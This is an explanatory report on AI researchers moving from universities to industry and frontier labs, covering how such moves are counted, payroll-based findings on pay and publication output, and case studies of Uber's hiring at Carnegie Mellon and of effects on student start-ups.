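# Researchers leaving universities for frontier AI labs: who moves, what it changes, and whether they should

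## Universities, AI companies and the ways researchers move between them

Since about 2013, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have moved in growing numbers from universities to technology companies. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that 68% of the AI researchers in a large United States sample worked outside universities by 2019. The best-known employers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called frontier labs because they train the most capable general AI models. In 2026 these companies also hired prominent biologists, economists, mathematicians and philosophers. Critics call the movement a brain drain, meaning that the university or the public loses something beyond the change of employer when skilled people leave. Assessing that claim requires knowing how universities and companies differ as employers, what qualifies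 as a move, and how accurately moves have been counted.

### Two kinds of employer

A professor in the United States usually begins on a trial appointment of about six years. The university then decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post that it can end only for serious misconduct or in a financial emergency. Tenure protects a professor's freedom to choose research questions, including unfashionable ones, but it does not pay for the research. Professors apply for grants, mostly to government agencies, and spend much of the money on doctoral students, who do a large part of the work while they train. In computer science, the most prestigious places to publish the results are conferences rather than journals, and hiring and tenure committees judge candidates largely by their conference papers.

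A frontier lab pays its researchers a salary and, usually, shares or share options, which can become worth more than the salary. It also supplies compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, on a scale few universities can afford. Its researchers don't have to write grant proposals, but managers decide which projects get people and chips, and the company decides what its staff may publish.

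Companies have used that control to very different degrees. In Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who then spent most of his time at Facebook, said that researchers there followed their own interests and could publish results that reflected poorly on the company. He was describing only the lab where he worked, four years before ChatGPT made AI research far more valuable commercially.

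### From company laboratories to frontier labs

Long before the current boom, AT&T (at Bell Laboratories), IBM and Xerox ran research laboratories whose staff published widely. *The Future of Computing Research* (Boules, Douglas and colleagues, 2016), a report on a round table of academic and industrial computer scientists, found that several prominent laboratories had shrunk or closed. Among the most highly valued companies, only Microsoft still ran a well-known one. Meanwhile, companies had begun to hire professors, and sometimes entire research groups, in fields that had become commercially useful, such as computer vision, speech and robotics. The report suggested that the two trends might be connected, but did not test the idea. Staff of the old laboratories published openly and went to academic conferences, so ideas could reach companies without anyone changing jobs. With fewer such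 laboratories, companies may have had more reason to hire the researchers themselves.

The turning point in AI came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, and it cut the error rate by a wide margin. It depended on a huge collection of labelled images and on fast graphics chips, and companies had more of both than universities did. In 2013 Google bought the start-up that had grown out of Hinton's laboratory, and all three men joined Google. The same year Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun of New York University as the first director of its AI laboratory. LeCun kept his professorship part-time.

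OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Sutskever among its founders, and later added a commercial arm. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its performance improves markedly as developers add data and compute. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and competition for staff intensified.

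In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). That researcher had co-founded a start-up, so the figure is a poor guide to what a typical professor could expect. In 2026 the hiring spread well beyond computer science, and tenured professors in several other disciplines were among those whose departures drew attention.

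### Four ways of counting

The easiest method relies on the affiliations that researchers list on their papers. If a researcher's papers list a university until 2016 and Google from 2017, the analyst records a move in 2017. Publication databases span the world and several decades, so this method has the widest reach. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) applied it to the OpenAlex database and found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave.

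The method works only for people who keep publishing. A professor who joins a company and never writes another paper disappears from the data, and the analyst cannot tell that move from a retirement. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers publish far less after they move to industry, so this gap is serious, and it is probably largest for the companies that publish least.

One solution is to track authors through another source. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) starts with almost 900,000 computer science authors and matches them by name and employer to job histories on a professional networking site. This yielded about 150,000 people whose careers could be followed whether or not they kept publishing, but it limits the sample to people who keep an accurate online profile. The study's "top firms" category also contains only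 Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so it includes Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Payroll records avoid the dependence on both papers and profiles. American employers report wages to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter, and the US Census Bureau combines those reports. For each author of an AI paper, Akcigit and colleagues searched for people of the same name living within 50 miles of the institution printed on the paper. They then kept the person whom that institution had paid within two years of publication. This matched 63% of paper-author pairs. They then calculated a transition rate, the share of researchers who had worked at a university in the previous three quarters and now worked somewhere else.

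That rate counts anyone who has published at least one paper as a "researcher", so it mixes doctoral students and junior staff with full professors. "Industry" means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals, and leavers over 45 tended to go into health care.

The records also leave out some income and some people, because consulting fees and certain doctoral stipends do not pass through unemployment insurance. They omit the value of unexercised share options too. Census Bureau confidentiality rules forbid statistics on very small groups, so it is hard to single out one young company. The series covers only the United States and ends in 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

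Surveys of new graduates are more current. The federal Survey of Earned Doctorates questions the graduates themselves and has consistently had answers from more than 90% of them, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The other main source is the Taulbee Survey, which questions computing departments in the United States and Canada. It is run by the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories. For the *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 141 of 226 departments and schools replied, down from 157 replies the year before. The response rate still rose from 50% to 62% because the association invited far fewer departments. The association also warns that larger and more research-intensive departments may reply more consistently than others. The published tables cover all of computing and do not name employers, so they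 do not show how many graduates went to frontier labs.

Press counts are the last method, and often the only one available for 2026. Journalists and bloggers compile lists of named people from announcements. These lists appear quickly and can record a person's field, rank and destination, which the confidential payroll figures cannot. But they don't show what share of a field has left, and ten departures are a much larger share of a hundred professors than of ten thousand. They include famous people but mostly miss postdoctoral researchers (those on short contracts after the doctorate) and professors who turned down an offer. Growth in a list can reflect more interest from reporters as easily as more departures.

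### The kinds of move

The most common route into a company is to join at graduation, before holding any permanent university post. The Computing Research Association reports that American departments in its Taulbee Survey awarded 2,093 doctorates in the 2024–25 academic year. The departments knew the type of employment for 1,515 of these graduates, of whom 935, or 61.7%, had gone to industry. Depending on what the other 578 did, the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 72%. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) puts the share of AI-related doctorates entering the private sector in 2023 at 70%.

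A graduate's first job may also not show where they will settle, because many spend a few years as postdoctoral researchers first. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore checked where people worked three years after the doctorate. The share in universities fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020.

Professors rarely give up a university post for a company job. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments reported 267 faculty losses in 2025. Of these, 105 people retired, 101 moved to another university, and only 20 (7.5%) took a job outside academia. Departments in the survey employed more than 3,500 assistant, associate and full professors, so those 20 were well under 1% of the total. The transition rate for AI researchers in payroll data had reached 3.4% by 2021. The two figures are compatible because the survey covers faculty in every branch of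 computing, while the payroll figure covers only AI and includes students and junior researchers.

The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 left to found start-ups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*.

A professor on leave is absent for a fixed period, often a year or two, and keeps the right to return. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google's cloud business and went back in 2018. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that Ben Levinstein, a philosopher and associate professor at the University of Illinois, had decided to give up his post there after taking leave to work at Anthropic. At the outset, nobody could have told from the paperwork which of them would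 return. The Taulbee Survey has no category for leave, and payroll data don't distinguish a professor on unpaid leave from one who has resigned until the university starts paying again.

A professor with a dual appointment holds both jobs at once. Facebook promoted this arrangement in 2018 as "dual affiliation", and Malik, for example, kept advising students at Berkeley. In an article quoted in Parekh's *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers*, several academics say such appointments are increasingly common, though Stefano Ermon of Stanford says his university wants its professors fully committed. Meta has extended the idea to students, some of whom work in its laboratory while earning a doctorate at a local university.

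Using payroll data, Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers who drew a second wage rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Both figures are too low because the data omit consulting fees. The method also assigns each person to whichever job pays more, so a professor who still teaches but earns most of their income from a company counts as working in industry.

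A company can also hire a professor by buying the professor's start-up, as Google did with Hinton's. These moves are easy to misclassify. Hinton took emeritus status at Toronto when he joined Google, so a department filling in a survey could correctly have listed him as retired. If a founder first leaves the university for the start-up, payroll data show a move to a small new firm, and the large buyer appears only later. Sanders and Schneier describe a newer variant, the "reverse-acquihire", in which a large company hires a start-up's leading staff without buying the start-up.

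Researchers also move from industry to universities. Departments in the Taulbee Survey reported the previous positions of 414 people they hired in 2025, and 55 of them, or 13%, came from industry. That is nearly three times the 20 who left for jobs outside academia, but the comparison overstates how well universities recruit from industry, because 15 of the 55 became teaching professors and most of the others also took posts off the tenure track. The survey does not distinguish returning professors from engineers joining a university for the first time. Using payroll records, which track individuals as they change jobs, Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the AI researchers who left universities stayed in industry over the next five years.

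## US payroll records of 42,000 AI researchers

Akcigit and colleagues were the first to link AI researchers' publications to government wage records. Their data cover 42,000 people from 2001 to 2021. Several of the paper's headline numbers measure something narrower than they appear to, mostly because of how the economists defined "AI researcher" and "industry."

### Joining papers to payrolls

The papers came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large open database of academic publications, and the wages from the Census Bureau's file of jobs and employers. The economists matched the two by name, location and employer. For example, a David Chen who wrote a paper at the University of Michigan in 2012 would be matched to a David Chen on its payroll in 2013, but not to one who worked for a car dealer nearby.

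The procedure misses authors who live far from the institution they list, as professors with honorary or second affiliations often do. It can also match the wrong person, since about 16% of authors in the database have a one-character first or last name. But the match rate of 63% hardly changed over the two decades, so poor matching is unlikely to have created the trends.

A person counts as an AI researcher if they published most often in one of seven fields: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science. The list omits robotics and speech recognition, while mathematical optimisation brings in people who work on scheduling and logistics. Biologists who use neural networks but publish mainly in biology are excluded.

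The label also appears to be permanent, since the definition has no rule for removing anyone. Someone who published once as a student in 2005 and then wrote software for a bank would still count as an AI researcher in industry in 2019.

"Academia" consists of two categories in the official classification of employers. One covers universities, colleges and professional schools, and the other covers business schools and computer training. Everything else is "industry", which therefore includes community colleges and independent non-profit institutes as well as companies such as Google.

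### Two-thirds of the people, one-third of the papers

On these definitions, industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, and its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%. Its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, and universities still produce most of the published research.

In the payroll data, the number of AI researchers at universities rose from about 3,800 in the first years to 12,000 in 2020–21. The number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500. The university share fell because industry grew about twice as fast.

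AI looks less unusual next to the same tables' figures for scientists in all fields. Industry's share of all publishing scientists rose from about 43% to 58%, an increase of 14 percentage points, while its share of AI researchers rose 17 points, from 48% to 65%. (The 68% figure is for 2019 alone.) Part of the rise in both groups may come from the label being permanent, because former students who published once accumulate in industry.

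Departures from universities cannot explain most of industry's growth. The number of AI researchers in industry rose by about 8,000 between the early and the late 2010s. Universities employed 8,000 to 11,000 AI researchers over that period and lost 2% to 3% of them a year. That is perhaps 900 to 1,700 people over five years, or at most a fifth of the rise. The rest must have entered the data another way. Some published their first paper from a company or came from abroad. Others had probably been doctoral students, who were also trained by universities but received stipends that never passed through the payroll system.

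About 6,500 of the 42,000 researchers, or 15%, must have worked in both sectors over the whole period, since 28,000 worked in industry and 20,500 in universities. Some of them moved from industry to a university.

### Pay at the top and on average

The best-known result is that pay for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while in universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to roughly $1.5 million. These amounts are in 2015 dollars and omit unexercised share options, so the actual gap was probably wider.

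"Top 1%" here means the 99th percentile, the level that one researcher in a hundred exceeds. To protect confidentiality, Akcigit and colleagues averaged the earnings of 11 people near that point. Industry had about 22,500 AI researchers, so about 225 of them earned more than $1.94 million.

The pay threshold for the top 10% is closer to the choice an ordinary senior professor might face. Over twenty years, it rose from $236,300 to $517,300 in industry, but only from $183,500 to $185,700 in universities, an increase of 1%. The gap between the top 1% in industry and in universities grew by about 400% in AI, compared with 75% for all scientists.

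AI researchers in universities earned an average of $73,000 in 2001 and $87,000 in 2021, a fall of 22% after inflation. National statistics show that average faculty pay across all subjects fell by less than 1% over the same years, so the 22% fall does not mean that professors took a pay cut of that size. The economists' explanation is that the AI group came to include more doctoral students and adjunct teachers, whose recorded pay is low. More recent salaries support this explanation. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that professors earn an average of $155,000, so a group averaging $87,000 a few years earlier must have included many people who were not professors.

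Top industry pay began to rise in the early 2010s, around the time of AlexNet. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that the new methods made good researchers more valuable to companies with data and computing power. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not test it against others.

### Age, sex and birthplace

The share of university researchers who moved to industry was 1.4% at the start of the series, 2.2% around 2010 and 3.4% in 2021, when about 97 of every 100 still stayed. The paper reports a 55% rise since 2010. Starting from 2010 slightly exaggerates the trend, because the financial crisis had just depressed hiring, but the rate more than doubled over the full period.

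Most of the increase came from younger people. The rate rose from 3.1% to 6.6% among researchers under 40 and from 0.6% to 1.1% among those aged 40 or over, so by the end the younger group was six times as likely to leave. The younger group includes students, who normally leave when they finish training, as well as assistant professors who gave up a career post.

The age gap between the two workforces consequently widened. The median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37, while in universities it stayed at 42. Among the best-paid tenth of each workforce, the median fell from 44 to 41 in industry and rose from 51 to 54 in universities, so the gap grew from 7 years to 13.

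Women's share of AI researchers in universities rose from 16% at the start of the period to 29% by 2020, while in industry it rose from 19% to 23%. Among the best-paid tenth in each sector, women's share rose from 8% to 18% in universities and from 11% to 12% in industry.

The pay gap between men and women narrowed in universities and widened in industry. Women in universities earned 79% of what men did in the first decade of the data and 83% in the second. In industry the ratio fell from 73% to 72%, and among the best-paid tenth the gap widened from 20% to 28%. These comparisons do not adjust for age, seniority or type of work, so they cannot show how much of the difference is unequal pay for the same job.

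The US-born share of AI researchers in industry fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021, while the Chinese-born share rose from 15% to 19% and the Indian-born share from 8% to 10%. Because industry was growing so quickly, the number of US-born researchers in it still more than doubled, rising by about 4,300. According to the paper's abstract, industry is increasingly attracting foreign-born researchers, but the paper has no birthplace figures for universities. The change could therefore simply reflect a larger foreign-born share among everyone who trains in AI.

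### Papers, patents and earnings after a move

To measure what changes when someone leaves, Akcigit and colleagues used an event study, which lines up people's histories by the number of years before or after an event. The event was a move from a university to industry between 2004 and 2018. They compared these researchers with AI researchers who had moved from one university to another. Both groups were willing to change jobs, which makes them more alike than leavers and people who stayed. The comparison was also between people of the same age, in the same field and in the same year.

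The result compares the change in output among people who joined companies with the change among people who changed universities. For example, if the first group went from two papers a year to one and the second went from two to three, the first group's output would be 0.5 times its earlier level and the second's would be 1.5 times. Dividing 0.5 by 1.5 gives one-third, so the method would report a 67% fall, although the first group's output had fallen by only 50%.

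The analysis includes only people who had spent four years on university payrolls before the move and, in the industry group, four years outside universities afterwards, which excludes anyone in that group who soon returned. The economists dropped the year just before the move, when people may be distracted by job hunting, and measured changes from the year before that. The analysis contains 13,500 yearly observations, which corresponds to roughly 2,000 moves across the two groups.

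The coefficients are natural logarithms of ratios, so the percentage change is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the coefficient, minus 1. For papers, the coefficient is −1.04, and *e* to that power is 0.35, meaning 35% as many papers as expected, or 65% fewer. The paper gives the fall as 63%, 64% and 65% in different places, and 65% is the correctly rounded figure. The last column below shows the uncertainty range calculated from the published standard errors.

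| Three years after the move | Coefficient | Ratio | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers per year | −1.04 | 0.35 | −65% | −71% to −57% |
| Patents per year | 1.84 | 6.30 | +530% | +120% to +1,700% |
| Earnings | 0.49 | 1.63 | +63% | +54% to +73% |

The 6.3-fold increase in patents is so large because the starting level was very low. The researchers who moved to industry went from an average of 0.06 patents a year (one every 17 years) to 0.38 (one every two years and eight months). Their publication rate fell to 35% of its earlier level, from 2.09 papers a year to about 0.7. On average, they published about 1.4 fewer papers a year and received about 0.32 more patents, or roughly four papers lost for each patent gained. The patent estimate is very imprecise, and the true increase could be little more than a doubling.

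The share of people publishing anything also fell. About 65% of the future leavers published at least one paper in the baseline year, and the estimated drop is 30 percentage points. The paper calls this a reduction of one-third, but 30 out of 65 is nearly half.

Researchers' paper output was down 25% in the year of the move, 49% a year later, 59% after two years and 65% after three. Research takes time to appear in print, so some of the papers published soon after the move probably reported work done at the university. The decline had not clearly levelled off when measurement stopped, so the long-run loss may be larger.

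The two groups differed more at the outset than the design ideally requires. People who later changed universities were already publishing 3.39 papers a year, against 2.09 for those who went to industry. They also earned far more, about $90,000 a year against $57,000, assuming the baseline pay figures are quarterly, since they make sense only that way. Many of those who went to industry were probably doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Matching on age removes some of this difference, but the economists had no information on academic rank.

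A 63% pay premium on the leavers' $57,000 gives about $93,000, which only brings them level with where the other group started. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what a tenured professor would gain by leaving. The premium is still well above the 23% that the same method gives for scientists in all fields.

The two groups' output followed similar paths before the moves, which supports comparing their papers afterward. The evidence is weak for patents, because the estimates are so noisy that they could hide a substantial earlier difference. The design also cannot separate the effect of working at a company from the preferences of people who choose to work there. Some leavers may have been tired of writing papers, while others may have wanted to publish but had employers who would not allow it.

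### Old companies, new companies and Google's twentieth birthday

Akcigit and colleagues also divided employers outside universities into "incumbents", which were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 staff, and all others. Among university AI researchers under 40, the annual rate of moves to incumbents rose from 2.6% around 2017 to 3.8% at the end of the data, while the rate of moves to other employers stayed at 2.6%. The economists link the rise to the publication of the transformer in 2017, because large established companies had plenty of the data and computing power that transformers need.

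The 20-year threshold for incumbents creates a timing problem. Google was founded in 1998 and reached the threshold in 2018, so a young researcher taking the same job there would ordinarily count as joining a non-incumbent in 2016 but an incumbent in 2019. Netflix and Salesforce, founded in 1997 and 1999, each reached the threshold within a year of Google.

Google becoming old enough to count as an incumbent could explain the entire rise in moves to incumbents. Universities employed about 12,000 AI researchers in 2020–21, and with a median age of 42, perhaps 5,000 of them were under 40. The rise of 1.2 percentage points is then roughly 60 people a year, which Google alone could plausibly have hired, given its size. If it did, and had been counted as a non-incumbent throughout, the incumbent rate would have stayed at 2.6% and the non-incumbent rate would have risen to 3.8%.

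The reclassification casts doubt on the claim that the additional young researchers who left went to old companies rather than young companies. It cannot explain why more left in total, because it only moves people from one line of the graph to the other. The published figures do not separate Google from the rest, but someone with access to the Census files could settle which kind of company the additional leavers joined by keeping each company in one category for the whole period.

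The category is also a poor guide to frontier labs. Facebook, founded in 2004, counted as a non-incumbent throughout the data. OpenAI and Anthropic would not count as incumbents until 2035 and 2041, respectively, so an updated version of the graph would put them in the same line as small start-ups.

Those two companies have become much more important since 2021. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced engineering staff for every one who left in 2025. The ratio was 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind over the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

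A high ratio can result from few departures or many hires, and Zeki's figures include recruits from any background, so they don't measure how many people came from universities. But they suggest that a series ending in 2021 is outdated on where AI researchers go, and much of the recent competition is between the labs.

### First jobs after the doctorate

Surveys of new graduates don't mix students with professors. *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence* gives the most widely quoted figures, in which 40.9% of new AI doctorates in the United States went to industry and 41.6% to academia in 2011. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20.0% to academia. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, published the same percentages in 2024, using data from the Taulbee Survey.

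Sternlicht attributes a nearly identical figure, 70% for 2023, to MIT and contrasts it with 20% two decades earlier. The 70% probably comes from a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which also relied on the Taulbee Survey and whose most recent data were for 2020. The various reports of "70%" therefore seem to repeat one source and should not count as separate confirmations.

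The latest Taulbee figure, 61.7%, is lower, but it covers all of computing. AI graduates have been more likely than others to enter industry, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the trend has reversed.

"Industry" is also a broad category in these surveys, and includes hedge funds, which according to Sternlicht can pay new PhDs $1 million or more a year in total. The surveys cover graduates' first jobs, so they miss students who leave before they graduate. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, described a star student with no professional experience who left the doctorate for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

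### The claim that young stars are 100 times likelier to leave

Sanders and Schneier gave a much larger figure, writing that some young, highly cited researchers were 100 times more likely than others to move to industry the following year. They attributed it to a 2025 paper with a model based on nearly seven million publications. The description fits *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, the OpenAlex study, which also reported that movers' later papers tended to be less novel.

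The ratio compares a researcher who is about five years into a career and among the most cited with one who is ten years in and has an average number of citations. Because the two differ in both experience and citations, the ratio combines two effects. For example, if being younger multiplied the chance of leaving by 5 and being highly cited multiplied it by 20, the ratio would be 100. It therefore doesn't show that young researchers in general are 100 times likelier to leave than older ones, or that highly cited researchers are 100 times likelier to leave than average ones of the same age.

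A ratio also does not show how many people leave. If the average ten-year veteran had a 0.05% chance of moving in a given year, the young star would have a 5% chance, and 19 out of 20 would stay that year. The seven million papers do not help much either, because they indicate the size of the database, and only a small fraction of their authors were young, highly cited and about to change sector.

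The method probably inflates the ratio too, because it misses movers who stop publishing. Highly cited researchers who join a corporate laboratory often keep writing papers, while an average researcher who becomes a software engineer may never publish again. Payroll records include both, and in those records researchers under 40 were six times as likely to leave as older ones. This figure compares researchers by age alone, so it does not contradict the larger ratio, but it is a better guide to how much age matters.

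Miserocchi and colleagues offer firmer evidence that companies pursue people with strong publication records. They compared authors whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the probability of moving to one of the six large technology companies in their study by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Since the two groups were otherwise similar, the difference probably reflects the companies' response to the publication itself. The pull towards these companies was stronger for men than for women, which fits the slower growth of women's share in industry. Across the whole sample, papers at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these companies more strongly than they predicted a university job.

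## Uber's hiring from Carnegie Mellon and the effect of departures on students

Wage records track the people who leave, so they contain little information about the colleagues and students who stay. In 2015, the ride-hailing company Uber hired about 40 people from one robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the best-known case of a company hiring away much of a university laboratory's staff.

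### Forty people from one centre

In February 2015, Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a "strategic partnership" with Uber. The company would open a research centre near the campus and work with staff and students on mapping, vehicle safety and self-driving technology. Some of that work would take place at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, which builds robots under contract for companies and government agencies. Over the next few months Uber hired much of the robotics centre's staff, including its director, Tony Stentz.

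Press counts of the departures differ. Kell (2015), in *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet*, repeated the Wall Street Journal's figure of six principal investigators (research project leaders) and 34 engineers, from a staff of more than 100. A Reuters article in Fortune, *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016), counted four faculty and 36 researchers and technicians. Popular Science's *Uber Powerful* reported a loss of 40 or 50 people from roughly 150. On these counts, Uber took between a quarter and 40% of the centre's staff, very few of whom were professors.

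The centre's engineers had been building driverless mowers, harvesters, excavators and combat vehicles, which, like self-driving cars, have to perceive their surroundings and choose a path. Carnegie Mellon also had a long record with cars, and in 2007 its researchers won the Urban Challenge, a Pentagon-funded race for driverless vehicles. According to Engadget's *Uber poached Carnegie Mellon's robotics lab to make self-driving cars (updated)* (2015), Uber took much of the autonomous vehicle team, including senior people who had been there for more than a decade. They stayed for a transition period to finish existing work before leaving.

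### What the centre lost and rebuilt

The most measurable loss was income from funded projects that some of the people who left had been leading. The centre's projects had brought in an average of $27 million a year in fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The university projected $14 million for fiscal 2016, a drop of almost half, and $17 million for fiscal 2017.

Staff numbers recovered faster. Herman Herman, who took over as director, told Motherboard in 2016 that the centre had about 115 people. That is a full recovery if it had just over 100 before the departures, but not if it had 150. He had cancelled two projects after delivering what the centre had promised. He said a project that lost nine-tenths of its team could hardly continue, but many Defense Department projects had lost only about a fifth and carried on. He also thought the publicity had brought in new clients.

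In March 2016 the university announced four new federal projects worth more than $11 million over three years. Uber had by then given it $5.5 million, which, according to Walters, would pay for a professorship and three fellowships in robotics, but the two partners had not started any joint projects. TribLIVE's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center* reported that Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, had described "a tough period of three weeks" after the departures. A year later he told Reuters that he was very happy with how things had turned out.

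Moore and Herman both had a reputation to protect, and a headcount doesn't measure experience. William Whittaker, who directed another robotics centre at the university, told Popular Science that he took ten years to train people of this kind and lost them in an instant. None of these reports followed the centre's students or measured its research afterwards, so the case shows that an institution can survive such a loss, but not how much damage the loss did.

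Uber did not get its self-driving cars into regular service. After a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018, it stopped testing on public roads for about four months, and in July it closed its self-driving truck project (Fortune, 2018). In December 2020 it sold the whole unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). As part of the deal, Uber invested $400 million in Aurora and took 26% of the combined company (Crowe, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*). The sale valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion a year earlier (Silicon Republic, 2020, *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies*). The unit was still based in Pittsburgh, so many of the jobs the university had lost had stayed in the city.

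### Counting professors and founders

Carnegie Mellon is unusually strong in robotics, and most universities could not replace 40 specialists so quickly. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, *Journal of Finance*, 2024) examines whether students at universities across North America founded fewer AI start-ups, and raised less money for them, after AI professors left. The detailed figures come from the July 2022 manuscript.

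The two economists searched LinkedIn for AI professors, using keywords and the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members from the three largest AI conferences. They examined 4,086 profiles of people who had held tenured or tenure-track posts and counted any new company affiliation as a departure, which produced the 211 cases. Of these professors, 143 were tenured. Of the 211, 141 had left their university completely and 70 kept a post there. In checks at four universities, the LinkedIn sample included an average of 71% of the AI professors, so the true number of departures was probably higher.

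One of the 211 departures happened in 2004, compared with 40 a year in 2017 and 2018. Later departures also involved more prominent professors. At universities that lost someone, the departing professors accounted for about 5% of all citations to the university's AI professors between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% by 2018.

Gofman and Jin drew their sample of founders from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups. It has 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded 432 AI companies. For comparison, they collected 1,531 founders of other information technology (IT) companies. AI founders are rare. The average university produced 0.67 per graduating year, and in most years a typical university produced none.

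### The size of the effect

For each graduating year, Gofman and Jin calculated the yearly share of a university's AI professors who left, both one to three years before graduation and four to six years before. The table gives their estimates for tenured professors, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Tenured professors left | AI founders | Other IT founders | AI start-up funding | Other IT start-up funding |
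|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4–6 years before graduation | −3.90 (1.07) | −3.00 (2.39) | −18.92 (5.82) | 0.23 (4.84) |
| 1–3 years before graduation | −0.82 (0.58) | −0.14 (1.25) | −7.90 (3.60) | 5.02 (3.39) |

Gofman and Jin report results for a one-standard-deviation increase in departures, a measure of how much departures typically varied. In the earlier window, this was an extra 1.2% of a university's AI professors leaving each year. It was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders and 20% less early funding per start-up, a drop of about $1.66 million against an average of $8.32 million.

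The 5% fall is in one plus the number of founders, rather than the number of founders alone. The economists analysed the logarithm of that sum because so many universities had no founders in a given year. At a university with the average 0.67 founders, the fall is about 0.08 founders a year, or 11%.

The average university had seven AI professors, so losing one over three years amounts to nearly 5% a year, about four times one standard deviation. In a separate check, Gofman and Jin recorded only whether any tenured professor had left in the earlier window. If one had, the sum was 20% lower (95% confidence interval: 10% to 28%). For an average university, that means about a third of a founder fewer per graduating year, or roughly one fewer founder over the three years affected.

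### Why earlier departures matter more

Gofman and Jin attribute the timing of the effect to whether students and professors overlapped. Someone who finished a four-year degree in 2014 would not have been taught by a professor who left in 2009, but may have been taught for two years by one who left in 2012. They think losing tenured professors matters more because those professors supervise more doctoral students and run larger laboratories. Some assistant professors also leave because the university has refused them tenure.

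This explanation fits undergraduates best, but the study found no clear effect on founders with only a bachelor's degree. It also fits master's students, whose programmes last a year or two, so a professor who left three years before they graduated had gone before they arrived. American doctorates often take five years or more, so many doctoral students had already enrolled when a professor left four years before they graduated. For them, the damage may come from losing a supervisor early, when they are choosing a topic, rather than from never having met the professor.

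The timing is also less clear for funding. Departures of tenured professors one to three years before graduation were associated with about 17% less funding, nearly as large a drop as for earlier departures, but this result disappeared when Gofman and Jin excluded master's students.

The estimate for untenured professors is too imprecise to show that their departures do no harm. The last students in the sample graduated in 2018, so the earlier window ends in 2014. The study's central result therefore predates both Uber's hiring in Pittsburgh and the peak of departures in 2017 and 2018.

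### Could declining departments explain the result?

A department in decline might lose its professors first and produce fewer founders later, even if the departures did no harm. Gofman and Jin compared each university with its own record in other years, so a department's constant weakness cannot explain their result. They also adjusted for changes in each computer science department's ranking. But that ranking depends on publications, so it would not reflect problems such as poor leadership or low morale until they affected the department's papers.

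Their main check was to look at other IT start-ups, which should also suffer if a whole university or city is in decline, and they found no statistically significant effect. For the number of founders, this is weak evidence, because the estimate of −3.00 is close to the −3.90 for AI and so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as the one for AI. The funding comparison is much more convincing, since the estimate is close to zero. Even so, the check cannot rule out a decline confined to the AI group, which would leave other start-ups unaffected.

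Two other results count against that narrower possibility. Gofman and Jin identified 424 AI doctoral students who had won prestigious fellowships, and found that universities did not enrol fewer of them after losing professors. A failing AI group would probably have had trouble attracting such students. The drop in founders was also largest at universities with top-ten computer science departments and after the departure of professors who worked on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Companies wanted these professors most, for reasons that had little to do with the state of their departments.

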